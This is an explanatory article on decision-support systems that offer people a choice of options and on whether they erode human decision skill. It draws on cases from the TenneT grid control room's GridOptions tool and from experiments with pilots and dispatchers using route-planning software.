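# Decision-support systems that offer people options, and their effect on human skill

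## What it means to offer options, and which human skills are at stake

A decision-support system is a computer program that processes information to help a person make a decision. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces and electricity companies use these programs, which date from the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, which lead through a branching series of questions to an answer, and their builders gradually added more knowledge of the field. Newer systems can also generate, evaluate and rank whole plans. In the military, a complete plan that a commander receives as an option is called a *course of action*.

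An *option-presenting system* is a decision-support system that generates and filters several possible actions or answers and leaves the choice to a person. The actions or answers it shows or allows for a given decision are its *option set*. Researchers disagree about how years of choosing from such sets affect a person's own ability to decide. The effect depends on which parts of the decision the system takes over.

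### One decision, handled two ways

Suppose a pump fails at a small town's waterworks at five in the afternoon. At the usual evening demand, the town's tank will fall to 20 per cent by morning. The engineers consider anything under 30 per cent unsafe, because the fire brigade draws on the same tank.

A *rule-based tool* maps conditions to a fixed action through rules written in advance. Here the rule might read: if the forecast level is below 30 per cent, start the standby pump. The condition holds, so the screen shows one instruction. An option-presenting system would show something like this instead:

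| Option | Lowest level overnight | Cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the standby pump | 45% | $400 | The pump is overdue for service |
| Buy water from the next town | 60% | $1,500 | The order must go out by six o'clock |
| Lower the pressure overnight | 32% | Almost nothing | Upper floors get little water |

No option is best on every measure. An operator who heard the standby pump grinding last week will probably buy the water. The people who wrote the rule didn't think to include that kind of information.

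*Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999), a report on dividing work between people and machines, describes a structured process, such as a formal procedure, as one that fully prescribes how someone will make a future decision. Such a process can draw only on what its designers understood beforehand. If they leave part of it open, whoever is on duty makes that part of the decision. The report also recounts the history of expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. Their promoters expected them to surpass human experts, but in most practical settings they proved useful mainly for supporting human decision-makers.

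*Recommendation-centric support* falls between the single instruction and the open table. Its main output is a finished recommendation, or a short ranked list of them, for the person to accept or reject. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Recommendations* that this design pushes people to reason backward from the proposed answer to the data, when they would otherwise reason forward from the situation to a decision. The line between this design and an open table is not sharp. If the waterworks table were sorted by overall score with the top row in green, many operators would treat that row as a recommendation and the other two as secondary. *Evaluative AI* gives evidence for and against several options without recommending or highlighting one.

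### How a system produces its options

The systems differ a good deal internally, but they tend to have the same parts in the same order: data, a model that predicts consequences, a generator of candidate options, a filter and a display.

The data are a reduced picture of the situation. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses *Z* for the state of the world, which the person observes, and *S* = *f*(*Z*) for the representation the system receives, which may leave things out. The grinding noise is part of *Z* but not of *S*. The predictive model then calculates the effects of a given action, such as the hourly water level with the standby pump running.

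The generator can be an optimiser, an algorithm that searches for the actions that score best on stated goals such as cost and safety. It can also be a trained agent, a program that has learned from many simulated attempts which actions tend to turn out well. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an agent that its developers first trained to run an electricity grid alone. When a power line is about to exceed its thermal limit, the agent uses its training to guide a tree search through single actions and sequences of actions until it has a set that would relieve the line. A third kind of generator is a team of software agents, today usually built on language models. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, a central program splits an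 officer's request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. A person must then approve any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons. This step lets the person accept or reject a recommendation, which leaves them less to decide than a choice among plans would.

The filter removes candidates that break a hard limit, duplicate one another or score badly. In *Narrowing Action Choices*, the agent assigns a value to each possible action in a given situation, and the system uses those values to decide which actions the person may take. This is a stronger intervention than showing a list on a screen, because an operator can ignore a list but cannot take a blocked action. The display comes last, and its order and emphasis also matter. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), which classifies interfaces for showing alternatives, notes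 that in some of them the agent selects a preferred option to present.

Human judgement can be lost at each of these stages. Sensors miss what the operator hears, and the optimiser's goals may count money but leave out the residents on the fifth floor. Losses are hardest to notice at the filter, because the person sees the three remaining rows and no sign of the fourth. Users can also bring their judgement back in. *Agentic Path Maps* lists interfaces in which users edit the agent's alternatives, ask for more, or write their own and let the agent work out the outcomes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) suggests that operators could likewise add their own plans to GridOptions, a tool in use in a power-grid control room, and compare them with the computed ones. The pipeline around the trained grid agent has a narrower feedback loop. After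 the operator confirms an action, the system takes in the resulting state of the grid as data, but not the operator's reasons for the choice.

### Who does which part

The best-known scale for such arrangements has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. In the wording that later writers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a complete set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The person's role shrinks further at higher levels, and at level 10 the computer acts alone. Systems that present options fall at levels 2 and 3.

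A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show who thinks of the options, which matters for skill. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, therefore split the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each task to the human, the computer or both. Two of their ten combinations fit the waterworks table. Under "Decision Support", the person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one and the computer implements it. "Rigid System" is the same except that the computer alone generates the options, so the person still chooses but no longer has to come up with a plan.

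People can perform worse when they and a computer devise strategies together. Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. The students cleared fewer boxes when they devised strategies with the computer than when they did so alone and the computer only helped carry the strategies out. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber reported that joint generation also did worse than generation by the computer alone. They suspected overload. The boxes moved fast and each trial lasted ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a planner who has an afternoon to think. It does give designers of time-critical systems a reason to let the computer generate all the strategies.

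Decision skill has at least four parts: framing the problem, generating options, evaluating them and choosing. Many airlines train pilots in a similar sequence called FOR-DEC, which Zhang and colleagues spell out as facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The dash marks a pause for reflection. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses a finer list from the decision researchers Yates and Potworowski. It separates evaluation into questions of prediction, such as what could happen after each action and what would happen, and questions of worth, such as how much the people affected would care and how to trade one outcome against another.

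A system that offers options generates them and does most of the predicting, leaving the person to weigh the options and choose. At the waterworks, the program calculates that low pressure keeps the tank at 32 per cent, and the operator decides whether saving $1,500 justifies dry taps on the fifth floor. In principle the person still frames the problem, though an alarm set at 30 per cent already determines what counts as one.

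Research on experts suggests that generating options is a skilled part of making a decision. Miller, drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein's work, says that experts use intuition to arrive at a few likely options and then test whether those would work. Much of their experience lies in which options come to mind. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider, an early theorist of interactive computing, proposed that people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and perform the evaluations, while machines did the routine preparation. In systems that present options, the machine formulates the hypotheses instead.

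### Erosion or practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case for worry. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants in which automatic controls handled normal running and human operators took over when something went wrong, which is when the work demands the most skill. But manual skill deteriorates without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they do so often. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore now be an inexperienced one. Their successors are worse off, because the knowledge needed to devise a strategy for an unusual fault develops only through use and feedback, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations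 could not be expected to have.

*Deskilling* is the loss of an unaided skill. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work from the start.

Bainbridge extended the argument from automatic control to advice, including lists of alternative actions. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Bainbridge also noted that people remember material better the more they have had to work out its meaning, so a display that makes everything clear at a glance may teach its user very little. A table of three options with the consequences already calculated is such a display. These claims are inferences from research on memory and manual control, and Bainbridge had no measurements of people who spent years choosing among computed options.

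That gap gives reason to expect the opposite. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who watched a machine act, an operator with an option table makes every decision. If judgement grows through use and feedback, this should help it grow, because the operator uses judgement in each choice and gets feedback from the outcome. An operator who once settled for the first workable plan now compares three, including some they would never have thought of, and can check the predictions against events. *A Conceptual Framework* predicts that exploring one's own plans beside the computed ones would support continuous learning and motivation. Miller adds that without a recommendation, operators have nothing to follow blindly. That should reduce *overreliance*, which means following the system when the person's own judgement would have done better.

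The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the same person could become better at comparing plans but worse at coming up with them. The hopeful argument is about evaluating and choosing plans, and it applies to coming up with them only if operators keep making their own.

Losing skill may matter even while the system works, partly because it can reduce a person's autonomy. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats autonomy as self-government with two conditions. The person needs competence, which includes abilities such as memory, imagination and planning, and the values behind the decision must be authentically their own. A person can fail to meet these conditions in one field of work and still meet them in the rest of life. On this account, being allowed to choose an option does not make the decision the operator's own. An operator who cannot tell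 a sound option from a poor one, or notice that a better one is missing, has the authority to choose but lacks the competence. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems make this worse because they seldom signal when they are likely to fail, so users cannot tell when to scrutinise them. They do not count every lost skill as a harm. For example, a programmer who writes worse code alone but better code with an assistant may have lost nothing important. They are more concerned about people losing the ability to judge decisions.

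### Why the system has to be switched off

*Aided performance* is how well a person decides while using the system, and *unaided skill* is how well the same person decides without it. Suppose inspectors grade every decision at the waterworks out of 100, and an operator working alone averages 75. The system then offers three options worth 90, 85 and 80 for each decision. An operator who picks among them at random will average 85, so the records would show a ten-point improvement even if the operator had lost all unaided skill.

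Both expectations are therefore compatible with good results while the system is on, and with *complementarity*, where the person and the system together do better than either does alone. Zhang and colleagues note that controlled studies often fail to find complementarity. Even where it appears, it describes the pair, so only a test without the system shows what the person can still do.

Such a test needs a comparison. Buijsman and colleagues describe students who wrote better feedback on one another's work with an AI tool, and clearly worse feedback once the researchers took it away. That drop shows that the tool had helped. Showing that the students had lost a skill, or never learned it, would also require their scores from before they used the tool, or the scores of similar students who never had it. For deskilling, earlier scores often exist, which is why *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper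 on medical training, describes it as the most visible kind of failure. Never-skilling involves no drop from an earlier score, so only a comparison group can reveal it.

Kaber and Endsley switched their automation off for a minute at a time, which measures how quickly people reorient themselves. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually run plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who does poorly in the first minute may therefore still have the skill to run the process and only need time to get a feel for it.

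Few studies meet these conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people are often more capable when working with AI, and that the field evidence that they become less capable without it consists of one contested study of colonoscopy, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. For systems that present options, the test must also measure whether operators can still come up with options themselves. An examiner who gives them three options on paper will measure only how well they evaluate and choose.

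## A power-grid control room that chooses among computed plans

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, which carries electricity at 110 kilovolts and above from large generators and neighbouring countries to the regional networks. Operators preparing for the next day can consult GridOptions, a program that computes plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the choice to them. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, it was the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. The operators' problem resembles the one at the waterworks, except that nobody could list all the possible actions.

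### Overloaded lines and how operators relieve them

Congestion occurs when the power flow through a line or transformer approaches or exceeds its capacity. If an overloaded line drops out, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and a chain of such failures can black out a large area. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) describe the strain on the Dutch grid in *GridOptions Tool*. TenneT first applied the program to a part of the 110-kilovolt network where land is cheap and requests to connect solar parks have risen sharply, so power now flows in patterns new to the operators. Elsewhere in the country, congestion has led to refusals of new or larger connections and to postponed maintenance.

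Operators have to plan for failures as well as normal running. Under the *N-1 rule*, the grid must still be able to carry its full load after losing any single component. If two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a flow of 120, neither is overloaded, but if one fails the other has to carry all 120. The rule therefore limits the pair to 100 megawatts in total, and a flow of 120 puts their N-1 loading at 120 per cent. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis that draws on observations in a TenneT control room, Koster (2025) reports that operators sometimes let N-1 loading reach 100 to 120 per cent for a while, knowing that certain failures would then cause an overload.

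One remedy for congestion is *redispatch*, which means paying power producers to change their output. It is slow to arrange and expensive. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites*, put the cost of congestion management in Germany at €2.9 billion in 2024. The cheaper remedy is a *topological action*, which changes how the lines connect inside a substation. Lines meet there on busbars, metal conductors that a switch called a coupler can join or separate. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrical nodes. The power then takes different routes, because electricity divides among the available paths according to how strongly each one impedes it. The operator pays no producer for this, but every switching action wears the equipment and carries a small risk of error.

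The difficulty is the number of combinations. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) counted between 19,590 and 39,180 permissible layouts, or topologies, for each hour of one congested day on part of the Dutch grid. A plan names a layout for every hour, so there are about 10^106 possible plans, the product of the 24 hourly counts.

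Trying actions one at a time doesn't solve this problem. On one grid that Westerbeck and colleagues studied, no single action relieved the overloads, but certain combinations removed most of them. An operator who tested each action separately and dropped any that made things worse would never find those combinations.

### From a forecast to a table of plans

GridOptions starts from TenneT's grid model and a forecast, made the evening before, of the power entering and leaving the network at each point. The first version covers nine substations and allows at most three open couplers at once. It discards layouts that leave a busbar with fewer than two lines or would cut off part of the grid after a single failure.

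For each remaining layout, the program calculates how much power each line would carry (the load flow) in every period of the day. It does this both with all equipment working and after each single failure. To finish in time, it uses the direct-current (DC) approximation, which replaces the alternating-current equations with simpler ones that a computer can solve quickly.

This produces too many results to combine into day plans, so a filter called Tetris selection keeps layouts that stay within the limits for many periods in a row, while ensuring that every part of the day has some candidates. This step already introduces a preference, because a layout that barely works all day can displace one that leaves far more spare capacity but works for only two hours.

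The program then builds plans. Imagine a chart with a column for each period and a dot for each surviving layout, so that a plan is a path from left to right. Each step along the path has a cost, which is a weighted sum of five objectives:

- line loading with everything working
- line loading after the worst single failure
- the number of moments at which operators have to switch
- the number of open couplers
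- the amount of switching needed to get from one layout to the next.

A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the path with the lowest weighted total. If all the weight is on switching, that path barely changes the grid's layout and may leave lines heavily loaded. Since no single weighting is correct, the program draws many at random and keeps the best few plans for each. It also adds plans that keep one layout all day.

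The system now has to cut many plans to a number that a person can read. Two useful ideas here are *Pareto dominance* and *quality-diversity search*. Let *f*ᵢ(*s*) be the score of plan *s* on objective *i*, where lower is better. Plan *s*′ dominates plan *s* if *f*ᵢ(*s*′) ≤ *f*ᵢ(*s*) on every objective and *f*ᵢ(*s*′) < *f*ᵢ(*s*) on at least one. Based on the scores alone, there is no reason to choose a dominated plan. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto front. Quality-diversity search sorts plans into distinct kinds and keeps the best of each kind.

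Here are four invented plans for a small grid with substations called North and East:

| Plan | Substation switched | Worst N-1 loading | Switching actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 104% | 1 |
| B | North | 92% | 3 |
| C | North | 95% | 4 |
| D | East | 96% | 3 |

Plan B dominates C because it has lower loading and needs fewer actions. It also dominates D, which needs the same number of actions but leaves the lines more heavily loaded. Plan A leaves a line overloaded, but no plan dominates it because it needs the fewest actions. The Pareto front therefore consists of A and B.

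A quality-diversity search that sorts the plans by substation also keeps D, because it is the best plan for East. If a maintenance crew will be working at North tomorrow, A and B can't be used, and an operator who saw only the Pareto front would have no plan left. Neither method keeps plan C.

GridOptions selects plans in much the same way. It groups them by the substations they affect. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average and several that need few switching moments. A usual day has four or five groups, which leaves 20 to 30 plans. The simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations then recalculates these plans with the full alternating-current (AC) equations.

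A table shows the operator the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers for each plan and period. Yellow and red mark loadings above the warning thresholds. Operators can sort and filter the plans, and open one to see what would happen after each possible failure. In an example from Viebahn and colleagues, the normal layout, with every coupler closed, exceeds the N-1 limit for many hours. Another plan, which switches two substations in the morning, removes the overload in all but one period.

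### How good the plans are

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent compared with doing nothing. They also say that the computed plans clearly improve on the ones operators often consider, but they give no figures for that comparison and leave a larger analysis to a later article. They do not report which plans the operators chose, or whether those choices were better than before, so the 10 to 20 per cent measures the quality of the options offered rather than how well operators perform with the system's help.

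TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans, because calculating a new set every day took too long and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they could apply it to a real grid. Each day the program recalculates how the listed plans would perform under the new forecast. The developers search for better plans offline, using data from past days, and update the list perhaps once a month after going through the new plans with the operators.

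Offering operators only a short list of layouts may lose less than expected. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) looked for layouts that were repeatedly the best choice. Using a standard test network with 118 nodes, they optimised two pairs of substations under 365 combinations of wind and demand, then kept the four most frequent layouts for each pair. Choosing among those four cut generation costs by up to 0.147 per cent, and the layouts also lowered costs in a simulation of a full year. The saving is small and the network is not a real European grid, but the result supports the idea that a few familiar layouts can work on many different days. A short list also gives engineers time to study each layout in advance for problems that load-flow calculations do not cover, such as short circuits.

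GridOptions uses random weightings, so its search may miss worthwhile plans. Groeneveld and colleagues, some of whom work at TenneT, developed a method that is guaranteed to find every worthwhile plan within set limits. It minimises four objectives: the worst N-1 loading of the day, the largest number of open couplers, the number of switches and the hours spent away from the normal layout.

The method relies on operators switching layouts only a few times a day. A plan with five switches consists of six blocks of hours, each with a single layout, and there are 33,649 ways to cut 24 hours into six blocks. For any one of these, the algorithm can find the best layout for each block separately, because the worst loading of the plan is that of its worst block. On a very congested day, the search took less than three minutes once the load-flow results were ready, though producing those results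 also takes substantial computation. The search found 83 distinct trade-offs, and the best plans reduced the worst loading to about 80 per cent, compared with 144 per cent under the normal layout.

Groeneveld and colleagues compared the exact method with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of plans by recombining and randomly changing them. In 30 minutes of computing time, the best version found 9 of the 83 trade-offs. None of its plans brought the worst loading below 100 per cent, although the exact method had done so with a single switch. An operator who saw only the evolutionary results could reasonably have concluded that switching would not solve the problem, and so paid for redispatch.

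The test of the exact search covered only one day, treated the forecast as certain and used the DC approximation. The 83 trade-offs correspond to 163,807,652 different plans, an average of about two million for each set of scores. Plans with identical scores may switch different substations, so someone still has to decide which of them an operator should see.

Westerbeck and colleagues, two of whom work at the grid company Elia Group, worked with larger search spaces and tighter deadlines. German operators spend about 45 minutes on this stage of planning and Belgian operators aim for less than 30, so a program must finish within 15 minutes to leave people time to review the results. The larger of two European grids has about 10^19 possible combinations of up to three substation changes and two disconnected lines.

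The program uses a quality-diversity method called MAP-Elites, which sorts layouts into 552 boxes, one for each combination of disconnected lines, split substations and reassigned connections. It keeps only the best layout found for each box, so it never judges simple layouts against complicated ones. It assessed 768,064 layouts in three minutes on graphics processors.

On this grid, the best layouts cut the total overload from 1,269 megawatts to 160. On the second grid, splitting two substations and disconnecting two lines cut the total from 2,637 megawatts to 905, while the two disconnections alone cut it to 918. Westerbeck and colleagues expect that operators would prefer the simpler layout, since the difference of 13 megawatts barely exceeds the usual forecast error. Operators would not have seen that layout if the program had returned only the one with the best score.

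Each test covered a single moment of a historical day, and planners at the two grid companies are still evaluating the program. The AC check was essential, because on the second grid only 16.9 per cent of the layouts that looked promising under the DC approximation passed it. Some of the rejected layouts made the overloads worse, and for many others the AC calculation never reached a solution.

### Whether a list without a recommendation can still steer

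*A Conceptual Framework* describes GridOptions as an application of evaluative AI, Miller's approach, and says that this reduces both overreliance on a system and the tendency to ignore it when it is right. Miller illustrates the idea with two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than a hundred people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. Their answers show which friend people like, but that friend may not be the one who helps them more.

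Miller argues that decision aids are sometimes wrong, that people are bad at judging when to trust them, and that a recommendation makes this harder because people fixate on it. Adding explanations has helped little, Miller says, partly because many people do not engage with them and partly because they only justify the machine's answer. Miller also cites experiments in which people had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation. This slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked this design least. Miller concludes that a tool should leave out the recommendation and help people test the options they are considering. The proposal is for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore.

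Planning the next day's grid fits that description well, but GridOptions only partly resembles Prudence. It shows the strengths and weaknesses of several plans without selecting a best one, and Miller allows a tool to narrow the options to a manageable number. However, it presents plans without waiting for the operator to propose something, and the operator cannot ask it about a plan of their own. The evidence Miller cites shows that recommendations have problems, but not that a table of computed plans avoids them.

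Such a table could steer its users in the same ways as the one at the waterworks. The filter can drop the plan they need, as the evolutionary search would have done, and the only row without red can act as a recommendation. The five objectives in the columns cover line loading and switching effort, so an operator who compares plans on those alone may overlook voltage problems or a colleague's workload.

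An operator can also rely too much on the numbers. Koster describes a congestion event in which a line climbed to 120 per cent although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator eventually traced it to a plant that had declared an output of zero but was producing 70 megawatts. GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting system, so every plan it computed from such a forecast would contain the same error. Carefully comparing the plans' advantages and drawbacks would not expose it.

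TenneT's operators have some protection against all this. They helped design the dashboard, they can re-sort the plans by whichever objective they care about, and they discuss new plans before adding them to the shortlist. Koster also saw them check one system against another before making a decision, because they are responsible for it. These practices probably do more to prevent overreliance than the lack of a recommendation does. Evaluative AI removes the single answer a person might fixate on, but it does little to reduce reliance on the whole set of plans.

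An experiment could test this by removing the best plan from the table or corrupting one of the forecasts, then counting how many operators notice. Researchers have studied how pilots respond to highlighted options, but none of the accounts of GridOptions cited here reports a comparable test with grid operators.

### What the operators still practise

The developers did not design the first version of GridOptions to teach. *A Conceptual Framework* states that it mainly supports decision-making and does not directly address learning, trust or motivation. The paper comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic networks. One of the paper's authors, Jan Viebahn of TenneT, helped build GridOptions and is the lead author of the GridOptions paper.

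They propose several additions, mainly letting operators compare their own plans with the computed ones. In the toy example, an operator might suggest opening a coupler at East in the morning and closing it at noon. The program could show that loading would reach 103 per cent at two o'clock, against 96 per cent for plan D. The operator would then have come up with an option, made an implicit prediction and found out what was wrong with it, the kind of use and feedback that Bainbridge thought skill depends on. Other proposals are alerts when a plan contains an action the operator has not seen before, questions about whether a plan agrees with what the operator knows, and feedback on the operator's own style of deciding.

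Operators who look at the table before entering their own plan will probably enter a small variation on what they have just seen. Asking for their plan first would give them more practice, but participants in the experiments Miller cites disliked a similar design, so operators might skip this step on busy evenings if it were voluntary.

Koster designed an interface along similar lines. It would let operators choose which substations the optimiser considers, start from a layout they trust, and see how several plans hold up as new forecasts arrive. Two experts from the project reviewed the design, but no control-room operators took part. One of the experts, the optimisation tool's lead engineer, questioned how much control operators needed and thought the optimiser should ideally work alone once someone had set its limits. If TenneT's developers follow that view, operators will get less practice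 in devising plans.

For now, operators still get some practice at generating options, because GridOptions works on the next day's forecast and many problems appear only in real time. When the undeclared plant overloaded the line, the operator thought of two ways to reroute the power, tested both in the live control system and found that neither was enough. The operator then isolated part of the grid, which removed the overload but left the grid without N-1 security, and arranged redispatch with two producers. The operator came up with all of these options under time pressure and got immediate feedback on them. Viebahn and colleagues list using GridOptions closer to real time as one of the next steps. That would help operators when they have least time to think, but it would also take away some of the practice that keeps them able to manage without the tool.

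The risk to skill is greater for new operators. According to Koster, many operators on the 110-kilovolt network began as field workers at substations, and TenneT trains its operators internally because no outside course covers the job. Current operators learned to devise switching plans before GridOptions existed. Their successors may see most day-ahead plans already computed, as rows in a table, and would then be at greater risk of never learning the skill than of losing it.

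It is unknown whether any of this is happening. Of these works, only Koster's study observed operators at their jobs. It covered eight people over two half-shifts, included direct conversations with four of them, and looked at the control room in general. It records that operators consult GridOptions to compare its plans with their own judgement, which is encouraging because it implies that they still form one. But none of the works on GridOptions cited here measured operators' unaided skill, before or after TenneT introduced the tool.

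Such a test would be fairly easy to set up. TenneT could give operators a congested day from its archives, switch GridOptions off and ask them for a plan. The exact method of Groeneveld and colleagues could then measure how far the plan falls short of the best available trade-offs. Repeating the test every year, and including new recruits, would reveal both kinds of loss.

### What European law asks of human oversight

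The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies AI safety components used in managing and operating the electricity supply as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

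Whether GridOptions falls under these rules is debatable. Lawyers might dispute that it is an AI system under the Act, because the 2024 version contains no trained model, and that it is a safety component, because operators could run the grid without it. *A Conceptual Framework* says only that the team is following the Act and that a full risk assessment is the first step.

There is time to settle the question, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The new date for uses such as electricity supply is 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will not require anyone to test what operators can do with the system switched off. Article 14 requires that operators be able to reject every plan in the table, but an operator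 who can no longer devise a switching plan would have none to use instead.

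## Dispatchers and pilots who are shown suggested routes and airports

When a line of thunderstorms lies across a flight's route, the crew and the dispatcher may have only a few minutes to compare plans, whereas TenneT's operators can take an evening. The dispatcher is the airline employee on the ground who plans the flight and follows its progress. Software now suggests routes and airports to both crews and dispatchers, and researchers have tested what people do when a suggestion is poor.

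Alaska Airlines tried a program called Flyways for six months from mid-2020. While a dispatcher is planning a route, Flyways suggests possible improvements, such as a slight change of course that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions, and the airline then licensed the program. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how well dispatchers told good suggestions from bad ones. Measuring that takes an experiment in which someone knows in advance which suggestions are bad.

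### Three versions of a route planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked thirty airline pilots to replan flights on a program called the Flight-Planning Test Bed. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. One screen showed a map with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. On the other, pilots could compare up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

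- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set the worst turbulence and rain they would accept and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a computed route at the start of each case. That route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

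All three versions gave pilots access to the same weather data, and the pilot always made the final choice. Pilots with the automatic version could accept the computer's recommended route, keep the original one, or use the tools provided to develop another.

In the first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, faced a solid line of thunderstorms. All thirty pilots went round the northern end. The computer's route turned towards the destination close to the forecast edge of the storm, and nine of the ten pilots took it with each of the two versions that could compute routes. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, only two chose that one, and six stayed farther from the storm.

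Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each version made pilots look at. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose every leg. They zoomed in to compare the possible legs at the first point where the route could turn south, and saw how near one leg ran to the storm. They then considered what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a national map and concluded that it was fine. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this, because these pilots did check the route, but at a scale that made the problem easy to miss.

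All the routes in that case were reasonable. In the second case, from Oakland to Joliet, the computer clearly helped. The storm looked smaller on its southern side, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the sketchers never looked at the wind map. With the computed routes, nineteen of twenty pilots went north.

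### A route between two thunderstorms

The third case was designed around a known weakness of the program, which treated forecasts as certain. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program's default settings produced an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. A western route was better.

One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten pilots who had the on-request version and four of the ten who had the automatic one. In groups this small, a difference at least as large as four versus one would occur by chance about three times in ten, so the counts alone are weak evidence. The pilots' spoken thoughts are more informative.

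Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out different kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several planned a western route but rejected it because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They had no other route in mind, so they returned to the computer's and gave no sign of considering that the forecast for it might be wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots came up with alternatives, as designers hope users will, but still accepted the computer's suggestion after rejecting their own route over a single problem.

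Drawing the route by hand didn't guarantee a good one either. The sketcher who chose the eastern route had built it leg by leg, picking whichever next point looked clearest, and never compared the full eastern and western routes. Another sketcher went east around the entire storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on tests with 27 dispatchers as well as the thirty pilots. They concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation, as well as how they judge the alternatives. This weakens the common argument that keeping a person in the loop guards against the program's mistakes in situations its designers didn't foresee. That person is a poor check if their view of the situation comes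 partly from the program.

The fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no single right answer. The northern route used about 2 per cent less fuel, and the southern route stayed clear of a storm drifting north-east. Ten of the thirty pilots preferred the southern route. Layton and colleagues took this as a reason to let people build their own routes, regardless of what the computer suggests.

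Layton and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, having the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south of it. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. Quality-diversity search similarly finds the best grid plan of each kind. But Layton and colleagues warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one that the computer had not found, or fail to notice that one of the routes shown was bad.

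### Backward and forward reasoning

Pilots who start from a computed route tend to reason backward from the proposed answer to the data, while those who sketch their own route have to reason forward from the situation to a decision. The same applies to choosing an airport. Suppose Hamburg airport closes and a screen suggests Hanover. A pilot who reasons backward checks Hanover's runway and weather and the fuel needed to get there, and finds no problem. A pilot who reasons forward starts with the closure, realises that every other flight to Hamburg also needs a new airport, and considers where those flights will go.

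A dispatcher or pilot who works backward from a suggestion may do each check correctly but never think of a factor that the program leaves out, because the suggestion determines which questions come up.

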